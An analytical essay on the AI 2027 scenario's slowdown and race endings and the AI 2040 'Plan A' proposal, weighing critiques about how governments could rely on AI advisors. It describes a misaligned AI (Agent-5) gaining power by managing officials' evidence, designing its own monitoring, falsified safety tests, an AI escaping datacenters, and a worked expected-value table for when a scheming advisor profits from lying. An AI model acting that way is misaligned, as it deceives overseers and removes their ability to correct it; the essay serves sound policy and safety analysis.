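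OpenBrain can slow down and still win back its lead because it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If OpenBrain had lacked this advantage, the misaligned AI would have been the stronger negotiator in July. It would probably have demanded most of the future for itself, and the aligned advisor might have saved much less.

*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* objects to this reliance on computing power. If computing power were always the main factor, the Chinese company DeepSeek wouldn't be so prominent, and Meta's Llama 4 would be excellent and everyone would use it. Kokotajlo and colleagues have a reasonable answer. Brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but by 2028 in their scenario, AIs do all the research in both countries, so the side with more chips also has more researchers. This answer doesn't fully settle the objection, because it depends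 on AI research working as they predict.

The same critic points out that only American AI is aligned in the story, so making AI safe and beating China always turn out to be the same thing. The scenario explains that DeepCent can't risk slowing down, has fewer alignment experts and settles for a quick fix. Even so, American leaders never face the hardest version of their choice, in which China has the safer AI and an American victory would make the world more dangerous. "We win, they lose" would be a terrible strategy in that case, but a loyal advisor might still help carry it out.

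### Harms's objection

Harms considers the race ending the only realistic path in *AI 2027*. He thinks the slowdown ending contains many "wildly optimistic miracles", and several of them have to happen before Safer-3 can advise anyone.

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 waits to be shut down. Harms expects that it would instead have read *AI 2027*, seen the danger and escaped from its datacenters as a precaution. Escaping would be risky, because humans who caught it would react much more harshly than they do to its lies about research, and it would lose most of its computing power. But Agent-4 loses everything by staying, so Harms is right that it had a reason to leave.

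He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. They are used to leading people, so they would probably conclude that the AI needed better oversight, when the real solution would be to build a different kind of mind. He is not confident in this view, because someone with an engineering background, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might influence them.

His larger doubt is about cooperation. If one country went back to a weaker model, he expects the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who wanted faster progress would take the models to other countries, and both governments would cheat by continuing their research in secret. *AI 2027* partly answers this, since OpenBrain recovers its lead and Consensus-1 makes cheating dangerous. But the treaty comes only after both countries have superintelligence, so it can't help them cooperate during the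 months when slowing down is most useful.

Harms also finds the fair election hard to believe. He expects Trump would try for a third term, and that this would either destroy the committee's cooperation or end with the AIs doing whatever was necessary to re-elect him. A President who already had Safer-3's loyal help might be especially hard to stop.

Researchers who select strongly for models that seem safe risk choosing models that are good at seeming safe. Harms approves of leaving the AI's written reasoning out of its training, but wants this danger stated more openly in the scenario. If the problem affected Safer-2, the later models that leaders trusted would inherit it.

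Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending so that humans would stay in control. They call it their best guess at how people could "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings, intense work on alignment and "virtuous people winning power struggles". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo warned that this ending is a "terrifying path" and shouldn't be anyone's goal. Because the writers chose events that would lead to a good result, the ending can't show how often trusted advice would save a government, but it is better evidence of how much they thought had to go right first.

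## When the advisor serves someone else

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, officials are lucky that the AI they defer to is on their side, but in the race ending, much the same officials take advice from an AI that isn't. After the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 therefore sets out to gather power and remove threats, without regard for the Spec.

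### From useful to indispensable

Agent-5 wins over the Oversight Committee first. OpenBrain starts using it internally in November 2027, and Agent-5 learns from the company's email and chat messages how to manage the evidence committee members see. They are fairly easy to persuade because they have already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. Agent-5 shows them prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy, from running power plants to winning the arms race, and they agree to give it more.

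The committee keeps the monitoring system, but Agent-5 designed much of it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, although Agent-5 hopelessly outclasses it. Using Agent-3 or Agent-4 instead is hard to justify because they cost more to run than Agent-5 and are less capable.

Agent-5 doesn't have to deceive the President directly, because it has already deceived the people he listens to. When China offers concessions in return for a pause, most of the American public supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees to continue.

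In December, Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and works like the best employee they have ever had, at 100 times the speed. Almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. Those who refuse are called luddites or dinosaurs and lose out to rivals who use it, even though their distrust is justified.

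In AI 2027, Agent-5 knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government within a few months, and most senior officials trust its advice. Losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. It slants its advice and brokers favors, for example by mentioning that a senator wants something and might support the user's agenda in return. It mostly follows the rules, though it might blackmail an unusually stubborn official, but only if it was extremely sure of getting away with it.

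According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. Officials have little reason to suspect this because the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier and less partisan.

By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It also shapes what they believe about the outside world. It convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can counter them within a few months. Senior officers put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. Each side's buildup then makes the AI warnings on the other side look accurate, so neither military can easily tell that its advisor is helping to cause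 the danger.

After the two AIs arrange a peace deal in 2029, leaders keep up a "charade" of leading. Trust in the AIs grows with every week that passes without an AI attack. In 2030, Consensus-1 still seeks permission before it builds factories in areas where people live, and easily gets it, but a few months later it kills them.

### Ordinary lobbying

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 influences officials through ordinary office politics and lobbying, though it gives better advice than any human lobbyist and reacts faster. The officials are also busy worrying about voters, jobs, the opposition and China. According to an appendix, even a superintelligence might not be able to talk a typical person into betraying their country, so the story leaves out that kind of persuasion. The appendix adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

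This is believable for November, when the committee already wants to hear that Agent-5 is safe. It is less believable for the months after, because a typical lobbyist isn't also the personal assistant of everyone he lobbies. Agent-5's position probably matters more than its charm, since it advises the company, the Cabinet, Congress and the military at once. A government that took advice from several independently developed AIs would be harder to capture this way, though some of those AIs would give worse advice.

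A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial, such as its apparent habit of playing down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests. Others reply that the safety cases are convincing and that earlier predictions of AI-made bioweapons and mass disinformation never came true. One of the safety cases is correct, in that Agent-5 would refuse malicious requests from bad actors, but this is not evidence about Agent-5's own goals.

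*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) imagines a takeover that depends less on winning officials' trust. An AI called U3 automates research at the company that built it while hiding its real goals. People worry about its alignment and its unreadable reasoning, but companies and countries largely ignore these worries because they are competing with rivals. U3 then secretly gains control of its creators' infrastructure.

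More skeptical officials might have delayed Agent-5, because it gets much of its power from people with the authority to grant it. They would have had less effect on U3, because the decisive mistakes happen inside the company. Governments would need to influence how the company responds to warnings, which calls for regulation more than better advice. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that presents the U3 story by Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, also says the story highlights the importance of government regulation.

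### China's leaders and DeepCent-2

Chinese leaders in the slowdown ending have more warning than the Americans did. By January 2028, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned too. But it won't risk slowing down, so it looks for a quick fix, and hundreds of experts claim to have one. Alignment science is so unsettled that almost any method has at least one expert, most likely its inventor, who will call it safe. The Communist Party gives in to wishful thinking, and DeepCent picks a method that seems good to everyone in the room, without any AI having to deceive them at this stage.

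The leaders' remaining doubts fade as the next model, DeepCent-2, proves useful to the military and the government. By the June summit, the leaders also have the results of the American-designed tests, which older Chinese models ran in datacenters that DeepCent-2 was guarding.

Those results were weak evidence that DeepCent-2 was aligned. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. If an aligned model always passes the tests and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time, a pass should reduce the official's estimate to about 9%. But if a misaligned model can falsify the results, it will always pass too, and the estimate should stay at 50%, however good Safer-4's test questions are.

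China's General Secretary takes the danger more seriously in the race ending. By November 2027, Chinese safety researchers have scared him about misalignment, which is partly why he wants a pause. But he also fears that America could use AI to overthrow his government, so American officials could easily dismiss his warning as a bargaining tactic. He can't stop the race on his own, and in 2028 DeepCent-2 agrees with Agent-5 to work against the humans on both sides.

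### Why a good record proves so little

Officials in both endings trust their advisor partly because its advice keeps working. Finnveden's warning about track records, that a scheming model could be honest for years and lie once, applies to both Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. *AI 2027* also explains how training could produce such a model. Only a small part of Agent-4's training is meant to teach honesty, and outside a fairly narrow range of checkable claims, the training can't distinguish honest statements from ones that merely appear honest. Officials who judge an advisor by its record have the same problem, because they can only score answers that somebody can check.

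A disloyal advisor also has good reasons to be honest most of the time. Suppose it would lose 1,000 points if it were caught in a lie, because it would lose its position and everything it hoped to gain from that position later. If a successful lie is worth *g* points and the chance of getting caught is *q*, the advisor gains (1 − *q*)*g* − 1,000*q* points on average by lying. The invented numbers below illustrate how its incentives change with the question.

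| Question | Gain from a successful lie | Chance of getting caught | Average result of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will unemployment be next month? | 1 | 50% | −499.5 |
| Will China keep to a treaty for five years? | 20 | 1% | +9.8 |
| Should the advisor have more autonomy? | 500 | 5% | +425 |

This advisor would always tell the truth about unemployment. If an official initially saw a 10% chance that it was disloyal, 1,000 good unemployment forecasts should not change that estimate, because an equally skilled loyal advisor would have made the same forecasts. The forecasts do show that the advisor is competent, but a competent advisor could do more damage if it were disloyal.

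A record is still useful for catching a careless or impatient schemer. Agent-3's flattery and cover-ups, for example, were visible in its everyday work. But Agent-5 is very patient, because it would lose only a tiny part of what it hopes to gain if it started colonizing space a few years later, and could lose everything if it were caught.

Governments could apply the rule they already use for human advisors with a conflict of interest, by not taking an AI's advice on its own autonomy, monitoring or replacement. This might have helped in November 2027, when the committee let Agent-5 argue for its own promotion. It would have helped less in 2028, because a report about Chinese weapons doesn't look like a request for power.

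### An advisor loyal to a faction

An AI could also be loyal to a few people while appearing to serve everyone. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, some of OpenBrain's leaders fantasize in November 2027 about taking over the world, although they don't describe it that way even to themselves. An executive might think he has to act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to himself. The President might think that nobody voted for the CEO, and that he should take control now and work out a long-term solution later. Both fears are reasonable, and either could lead to a dictatorship.

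People at real AI companies have worried about this too. *AI 2027* quotes an email from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned both men against creating a structure that would let someone become a dictator.

The easiest power grab to imagine is a military coup. Once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than human soldiers, whoever the AIs obey controls the army. But a leader could also use AI to gain power politically, by replacing his subordinates with loyal AIs. Where the law requires a human, he could appoint the most loyal person he could find and tell them to follow the AI's instructions. A President who did this would have the whole executive branch working for his political agenda. His AI could also advise him on alliances, campaigns and deals that each left him slightly better off.

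His rivals might have no comparable advice, or they might have an AI that seemed helpful but secretly gave them bad advice for his benefit. Exclusive access is easy to notice because the people without it know they lack it. Deliberately bad advice is much harder to detect in politics, where good strategies often fail and nobody can rerun an election to see whether different advice would have won. Equal access, like the arrangement for the 2028 election, prevents exclusive access but would spread bad advice further if the AI were secretly loyal to one side.

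A small group of executives and security staff could make the AIs secretly loyal to them and have each generation build the next the same way. The President could instead openly claim command of military AIs as commander-in-chief. If the Spec openly requires AIs to obey the CEO, the CEO could order them to make their successors secretly obedient to him. *AI 2027* says this would probably not be illegal, so training AIs to obey the law might not prevent it. It compares this to a leader who changes an institution's hiring process to select for loyalists, except that AIs could be more consistently loyal than any person.

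Nobody tries to make the AIs secretly loyal to them in November 2027. Some of the people who could are decent, while others worry that their allies would back out or that the AIs would betray them. They would also have to deceive the alignment team, which is trying to save their lives. Safer-1's readable reasoning makes a plot harder too, because it can reveal a hidden loyalty to a person as well as the AI's own schemes. This protection weakens by February 2028, when leaders start to rely on Safer-3, whose reasoning people can't read.

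Plotters have a good reason not to attempt a coup with AI, since the AI might betray them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report about how a small group could use AI to seize power, thinks that anyone who tried this would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter adds that a successful human coup would be some evidence that alignment was working, since the AIs would have handed power to the plotters instead of keeping it.

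### Safeguards for strategic advice

*AI 2027* doesn't treat a power grab as inevitable. If developers can align an AI to a person, they can very likely align it to the rule of law too. They could test military AIs extensively to make sure they would refuse to help with a coup. In a genuine constitutional crisis, those AIs could follow their best interpretation of the law or leave the matter to the human military. For AIs that give political and strategic advice, the appendix suggests three further safeguards:

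- AIs choose what advice to give according to transparent principles.
- Broad groups of people share certain capabilities, so that no person or faction has access to much better ones than everyone else.
- Many people, with help from their own AIs, monitor any use of particularly powerful capabilities.

The slowdown ending includes shared logs and equal campaign access, but its transparency is poor. Published principles would at least have revealed the secret instructions in OpenBrain's public model and the topics on which people's phone advisors weren't honest. Real companies already publish such documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, but publishing them can't prove that the AI follows them or that it has no other instructions.

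These safeguards are designed for an AI that does what its developers intended, and they would do little to stop Agent-5. Agent-5 would ignore even a perfect published Spec. Broad access doesn't help either, because when OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, an AI with its own agenda advises everyone. Monitoring could help if the monitors had AIs that were both independent and capable enough, but OpenBrain relies on a system that Agent-5 has subverted.

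*AI 2027* predicts that many people would support the safeguards, either out of idealism or to protect themselves from someone else's power grab, and that some powerful people would resist them. It doesn't say which side would win.

### Officials who no longer decide

Officials could lose control even if nobody was plotting against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could slowly erode human influence over society's main systems, to the point of existential catastrophe. Current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI, a sudden technological leap or even a single transformative advance.

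In a government, this might begin when a minister accepts an AI's draft of a policy because it is better than her staff's. After this happens a few hundred times, her department stops hiring analysts. Several years later, she still signs every decision, but nobody who works for her could write an alternative, even though each step was sensible and the AI was honest throughout.

The slowdown ending has an economic version of the same problem. By 2029, people can see that almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, which *AI 2027* compares to a poor country with giant oil fields. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them, so they could lose influence over officials at the same time that officials are losing influence over AI.

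An observer would find it hard to tell when officials had stopped deciding. In mid-2028, they accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends, but sensible officials might do the same with an honest advisor that was much smarter than they were. Whether they could still refuse would be a more informative test. To refuse, they would need to recognize bad advice, have people who could produce another plan, and have a system that would carry it out. China's leaders discover in 2030 that they lack a system that would carry out their plans, when their AIs sabotage their attempt to suppress the protests.

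*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. This matters because governments are among the few institutions that could interrupt that progress. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose influence without a transformative advance, a pause on new models might not be enough, because existing AI could keep replacing human judgement in government during the pause.

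Kulveit and colleagues call for more research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and ways to strengthen human influence. Even an honest advisor that everyone shared could leave officials unable to manage without it, so safeguards against biased or secret advice wouldn't solve this problem. A government could keep enough human analysts to do without its AI, but its decisions would be slower and often worse. Like the officials who refuse to use Agent-5 in December 2027, it might also lose out to less careful rivals.

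## A slower route in which many people have AI advisors

In both endings of *AI 2027*, officials come to rely on one company's AI, and they do so in a hurry because China is close behind. *AI 2040* is meant to change both conditions. The United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, companies publish their AI research, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. In the meantime, a voter or a junior member of Congress should be able to use AI roughly as good as the President's.

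### The choice in 2029

The blogger Zvi (2026) summarizes how the deal comes about in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. By 2028, AI is so obviously the main issue that the presidential election centers on it, and the candidates campaign on bold proposals. The winner carries one out in 2029.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, several "Mythos moments" have by then convinced the government that it is losing control of events. These are named after Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed the White House in 2026. Analysts still warn that if America slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage. The President therefore offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts because its leaders have similar worries about the speed of AI and, since they are losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

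Unusually, the scenario has America make only good choices while every other country acts in its own interest, even if that means trying to thwart America. It therefore predicts that China would accept the deal, which critics can dispute, but assumes that the President is wise. Presidential terms begin in 2029, 2033 and 2037, so the assumption has to cover as many as three presidents keeping to the deal before 2040.

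### How each country checks the other

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat as much as it can. They start with new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on those two. The two governments tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors.

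Next, the two countries look for existing chips. Most are in datacenters the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. They then move the chips to licensed datacenters, where each side can monitor the other's work. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but *Introducing Plan A* says it would take only a year or two to develop. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the initial cost of the hardware at less than $10 billion.

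Each government still regulates its own companies. If the deal collapses, each can also destroy the other's new datacenters (the plan's "mutually assured compute destruction"). Kokotajlo's reason is that computing power will keep growing during the slowdown. Without a way to remove the new chips, a renewed race could start with 10 or 100 times the computing power of the old one and go even faster.

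From the early 2030s, both countries raise the limit on AI capability together. *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons not to go more slowly. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The 1.5% of chips that nobody can find could produce a dangerous AI, although the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on much smaller machines, which inspectors would struggle to find.

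One reader who replied to Zvi doubts that anyone could hold AI at this level for years. He expects superintelligence within a few years of the plan's start, because millions of AIs would be working at the level of top experts. In the discussion of the *AI 2040* announcement, one of the scenario's writers answered that companies would have to show that they could control their AIs at each level. If control failed earlier than expected, the pause would have to come earlier too. This rule is sensible, but it requires governments to notice the failure in time.

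### Deciding what to allow

A scene set in 2031 shows how officials use this information. A Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI that keeps learning on the job. The method could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks that examine a model before its release. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent assessors want a ban. The President calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, make threats and yell at each other. Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

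This process is much better informed than the one in October 2027, when the White House learned about Agent-4 only after someone leaked a memo. Officials can compare assessments from many groups that don't depend on one company for their facts. But the final decision still depends on two leaders and how much pressure each can apply.

It also depends on the President having time to decide. A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement imagines how a similar case might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that seems to make its AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worry about a datacenter in the ocean harming fish. It is also handling complaints about bias in European AI and persuasion in Brazilian AI. By the time it asks India for details, other companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the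 method may make AIs more inclined to scheme, but the President is busy with a speech about the fish and a war in the Middle East.

The commenter accepts that AI assistants would help the regulator but doubts they would fix the dysfunction. He thinks this kind of regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and would rather restrict chips and the factories that make them, because governments are better at controlling physical objects. His story shows a limit on what advisors can do. They could read every paper within minutes and tell the President which one mattered most, but the President would still have to decide how many threats of war he could credibly make in a month.

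### Advisors for voters, politicians and the media

Plan A relies on AI advisors to make its more ambitious policies politically possible. *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario's "AI for Epistemics" supplement, in which today's forecasting tools develop into a wide range of advisors that voters, politicians and the media use to predict the effects of different policies. The hope is that trustworthy AIs could convince people that a recommended policy would go well, and that the alternative would be mass poverty, rule by a few technology owners, or worse. Politicians could then support larger changes than they would normally dare to.

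One such change is the citizen's dividend, a payment to everyone that replaces lost wages. It starts in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs. But the dividend is weak evidence that advice would change politics, because the economy is growing so fast that paying it is easy.

Limits on growth are a harder test. If the American and Chinese economies started equal and grew by 150% and 100% a year, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. China might respond sooner than that. The countries in the deal, which the scenario calls the Consortium, confine the fastest growth to monitored economic zones and cap the production of robots and chips. In 2032, the United States is allowed 80 million robots, and companies pay around $200,000 for a permit to add one. Voters have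 to accept being poorer than they could be so that a rival doesn't feel threatened, and a forecast they trusted might persuade them.

However, it wouldn't show the two countries what was fair. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while America would object to one based on how many robots each country already had. The reviewer also sees some risk that the cap would become a partisan issue in America, with Democrats wanting it strict to protect jobs and Republicans wanting it loose to create wealth.

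People have several reasons to trust the advisors. Companies have to publish how they train their AIs and what values they give them, which Kokotajlo compares to the ingredient label on food. Many companies in different countries sell similar products, so an advisor that slanted its answers would stand out. In 2033, companies also come under pressure to train "truthseeking" AIs. Reliable lie detectors for AI arrive in 2037, and by 2038 developers have a standard way to train an AI to be honest.

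The dates matter, because officials make many of the largest decisions before they have the best reasons to trust their advisors.

| Date | Decision | What officials can go on |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Make the deal with China | Human analysts and AIs that nobody can fully verify |
| 2031 | Ban AI that learns on the job | Published research and rival assessments |
| 2032–2033 | Cap robots and start the dividend | Forecasting tools, and the first push for truthseeking AIs |
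| Mid-2030s | Stop at the level of top experts | Capable AIs that may still be misaligned |
| 2040 | Give AIs control of nuclear weapons | Lie detectors and a mature science of alignment |

The AI advisors can't help make the deal, because the deal is meant to produce them. This is partly why the scenario has to assume a wise President.

The advisors of the mid-2030s might not be fully aligned, so the plan relies mainly on controlling them. They run in guarded datacenters whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the advisors do and report anything suspicious to people, who can also read the advisors' reasoning. These measures protect well against escape, but an advisor could still mislead a senator in the course of its normal work. The monitoring AIs could notice slanted advice, as long as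 they didn't share the slant.

Advisors may also affect what people want. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that humans would still think at their normal speed but would constantly talk to assistants thinking 100 times faster, and he expects society to change at a pace somewhere in between. Today's political factions would be destroyed and rebuilt, and new ideologies would respond to ideas that AIs had discovered. Some voters would then judge policies by values they had picked up from the same kind of AI that was forecasting the results.

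### Who can read the advice

Wide access to AI advisors helps a politician less if the government can read her conversations with them. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic points out that the monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. In this future, that includes running a business or planning an election campaign.

In the scenario, users get some privacy through "zero data retention", under which companies don't store what users write. According to the critic, full protection would cover computing power equal to at most 100,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), a weaker version would cover another 100 million H100-equivalents, and 100 billion would have no protection. Only about a millionth of the total would be fully private, and the AIs running on it would be fairly weak. An opposition candidate who wanted the best strategic advice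 would have to trust the government not to look at their conversations.

Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work fairly well with a much larger private share. He also thinks surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, in which fewer companies and countries have advanced AI and the public knows less about it. Another commenter suggested that companies might compete on privacy, since the deal prevents them from competing on capability. Another critic noted that the governments carrying out the plan could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else. Kokotajlo agreed that they might, but argued that several governments sharing power would still be much better than a single dictator.

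### The handover around 2040

Once people are very certain that their AIs are fully aligned, governments give the AIs control of what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer". The American President and China's leader still decide ordinary policy. But if someone attempts a coup or tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. In the plan, people are by this stage the main remaining danger, because they could start a nuclear war or secretly break the deal.

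A president who never planned a coup might not miss these powers, but the AI would have to judge which orders had no good reason behind them. Suppose a president orders a strike because she believes an attack is coming, and the AI thinks her intelligence is wrong. She would no longer have the final say, and she would have no force to overrule the AI if it was mistaken. *Introducing Plan A* doesn't explain who would decide whether a disputed order counted as ordinary policy.

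Officials would get their assurance mainly from alignment research, done largely by AIs. Researchers would first use imperfectly aligned AIs, under close control, to produce AIs that did honest research. These AIs could then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI whose alignment people could prove. A president couldn't check such a proof herself, but scientists from rival countries could, and she might reasonably trust a result they agreed on.

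Some critics doubt that this research would reach the right answer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Zvi quotes, thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably convince themselves of something false. He suspects that the correct conclusion would be to back away from modern methods and that people would be unlikely to accept it. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* gives lie detection about a 70% chance of becoming reliable in time. He also worries that AIs that sincerely but wrongly believe they are aligned would pass any lie detector.

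Under the plan, governments don't have to hand over control in 2040, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. *Introducing Plan A* adds that the AIs start building superintelligence soon after the handover only for the sake of the story, and that if they asked to wait until 2100, people should let them. Zvi reports that the scenario's writers would prefer a slower handover than the one they depicted.

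### Four other plans

*AI 2040* sketches four other ways America could respond. The middle column of the table follows Zvi's short descriptions, and the last column is an inference about what each plan requires.

| Plan | What the President does | What the President needs to be like |
|---|---|---|
| A: Coordinated Slowdown | Makes a deal with China | Willing to admit Chinese inspectors and give up much of America's lead |
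| B: Fight China | Sabotages other AI projects to buy time | Willing to risk retaliation, and to use the time for safety |
| C: Burn the Lead | Uses up America's lead to be more careful | Able to stop when warned, even with China close behind |
| D: Race to ASI | Lets the race to superintelligence continue | Confident that companies can control what they build |
| S: Shut It All Down | Stops AI development | Willing to forgo AI's benefits and keep a ban in place for decades |

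Plan C is roughly the situation in *AI 2027*, except that officials are somewhat more aware of the danger. It requires a lead large enough to be worth using up, and Larsen and colleagues don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead.

Plan S is the most serious rival to Plan A, and one of the scenario's writers conceded in the discussion that it might be better. Under Plan S, governments ban AI research, and computer scientists come to regard it much as biologists regard human cloning. The main objection is that the ban would eventually collapse, leaving the world back where it started. A commenter proposed destroying many existing chips and the machines that make new ones, so that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. The writer replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A, where everyone else has advanced AI, but might give its owner a decisive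 advantage in a world that had given up computing.

A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement pointed out that it omits an obvious option, a government takeover of the AI companies. He thinks that if candidates were competing to offer voters the boldest answer to AI, this option would beat the others because it is so simple. He also doubts that a president who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. His point weakens the claim that the five plans cover the main possibilities. A government takeover would also put the best advisors back under one authority, which is what Plan A tries hardest to avoid.

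### Testing a plan by writing it out

Kokotajlo gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and thinks that even if it does, the chance of total catastrophe is about 15%. He told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Larsen and colleagues defend the scenario as a test of their own policy, and ask critics to compare it with other worked-out plans rather than with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices.

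Richard Ngo, who gave feedback on drafts, objected to what he called "selective optimism". Readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. For example, the Consortium's wise decision to pause could be a prediction that such a body would make good decisions, or only a hope that it would. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the goals from the events included for realism, but many readers will see only the story.

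Writing the story out tests Plan A best where the writers went into detail, as they did on finding and monitoring chips. It tells us less about how governments would settle disputes, which the writers left largely open. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this a huge problem and asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements normally limit how countries may pressure each other, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules do. Under Plan A, each country could cripple the other's economy, with no agreed procedure to follow first.

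Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even muddling through with full transparency would improve significantly on today. In his interview with Rodriguez, he compared the deal to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, although the two countries would still spy on each other. The comparison makes cooperation between rivals more believable, but those allies had a visible common enemy. As the critic notes, a government can detect incoming missiles by radar, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI was becoming dangerous. A government might even destroy the datacenters for another reason, for instance because its own economy depended on them less.

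Other critics don't expect superintelligence soon, in which case the plan would achieve very little for the sacrifices involved. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, is unsure who is right. He suggests agreeing now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%, which each side could accept because it expects events to prove it right. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have rushed past many supposed red lines before.

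### Would China sign, and would it cheat?

China signs the deal because it would otherwise lose. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* isn't sure China would see things that way. He puts America's lead in AI at about eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A confident, rising country might not accept one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid a defeat it didn't expect. Kokotajlo concedes this would weaken the argument, but says that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal.

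This reply helps only if the trailing side wants a deal and the leading side will grant one. According to Zvi, some critics think China would accept equality with America but never permanent second place, while America would insist on staying ahead. He admits there might then be no deal both could accept, but notes that many peace treaties looked impossible before they were signed.

China's leaders may also want different things from the country as a whole. *AI 2040* distinguishes carefully between the President, Congress and company leaders in America, but treats China more like a single person. A commenter on the scenario's announcement argues that the deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi and his circle, who would have to approve it. Another commenter replies that Chinese leaders who lost the race could be overthrown or killed, so even a selfish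 leader should prefer the deal, though this is true only if he believes he is losing.

After signing the deal, China could continue developing AI in secret. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks this is much more likely than 10%, because the deal would slow America down even if the secret project achieved nothing. Published research would help too, since a hidden team could copy every new method without having to develop it.

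Kokotajlo's main answer is that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. If the hidden chips started at 1.5% of the total and the open supply doubled every year, the hidden share would fall to about 0.05% after five years. But the hidden project could ignore the limit on capability, so it might still build a superintelligence first if better algorithms mattered more than chips. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the scenario's team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore one of the least certain numbers in the plan, although much of the schedule depends on it.

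Kokotajlo has changed his mind since publishing the scenario and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Chinese AI depends heavily on American advances, so he expects slowing America would slow China too. A President could begin without waiting for Beijing, but would have to persuade Americans that China wouldn't use the slowdown to overtake them.

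## How assumed speed limits what governments can do

Plan A slows AI down so that officials have time to think. Without such a plan, how far AI advances while they decide depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier. Suppose a government takes 30 days to decide whether a company may keep using a model. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes 45 days' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. At 10 it makes 300 days' worth, and at 50 it makes 1,500 days' worth, or just over four years.

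| Multiplier | When OpenBrain reaches it | Algorithmic progress in 30 days | Overall AI progress in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Early 2026 | 45 ordinary days | 38 ordinary days |
| 10 | June 2027 | 300 ordinary days | 165 ordinary days |
| 50 | September 2027 | 1,500 ordinary days | 765 ordinary days |

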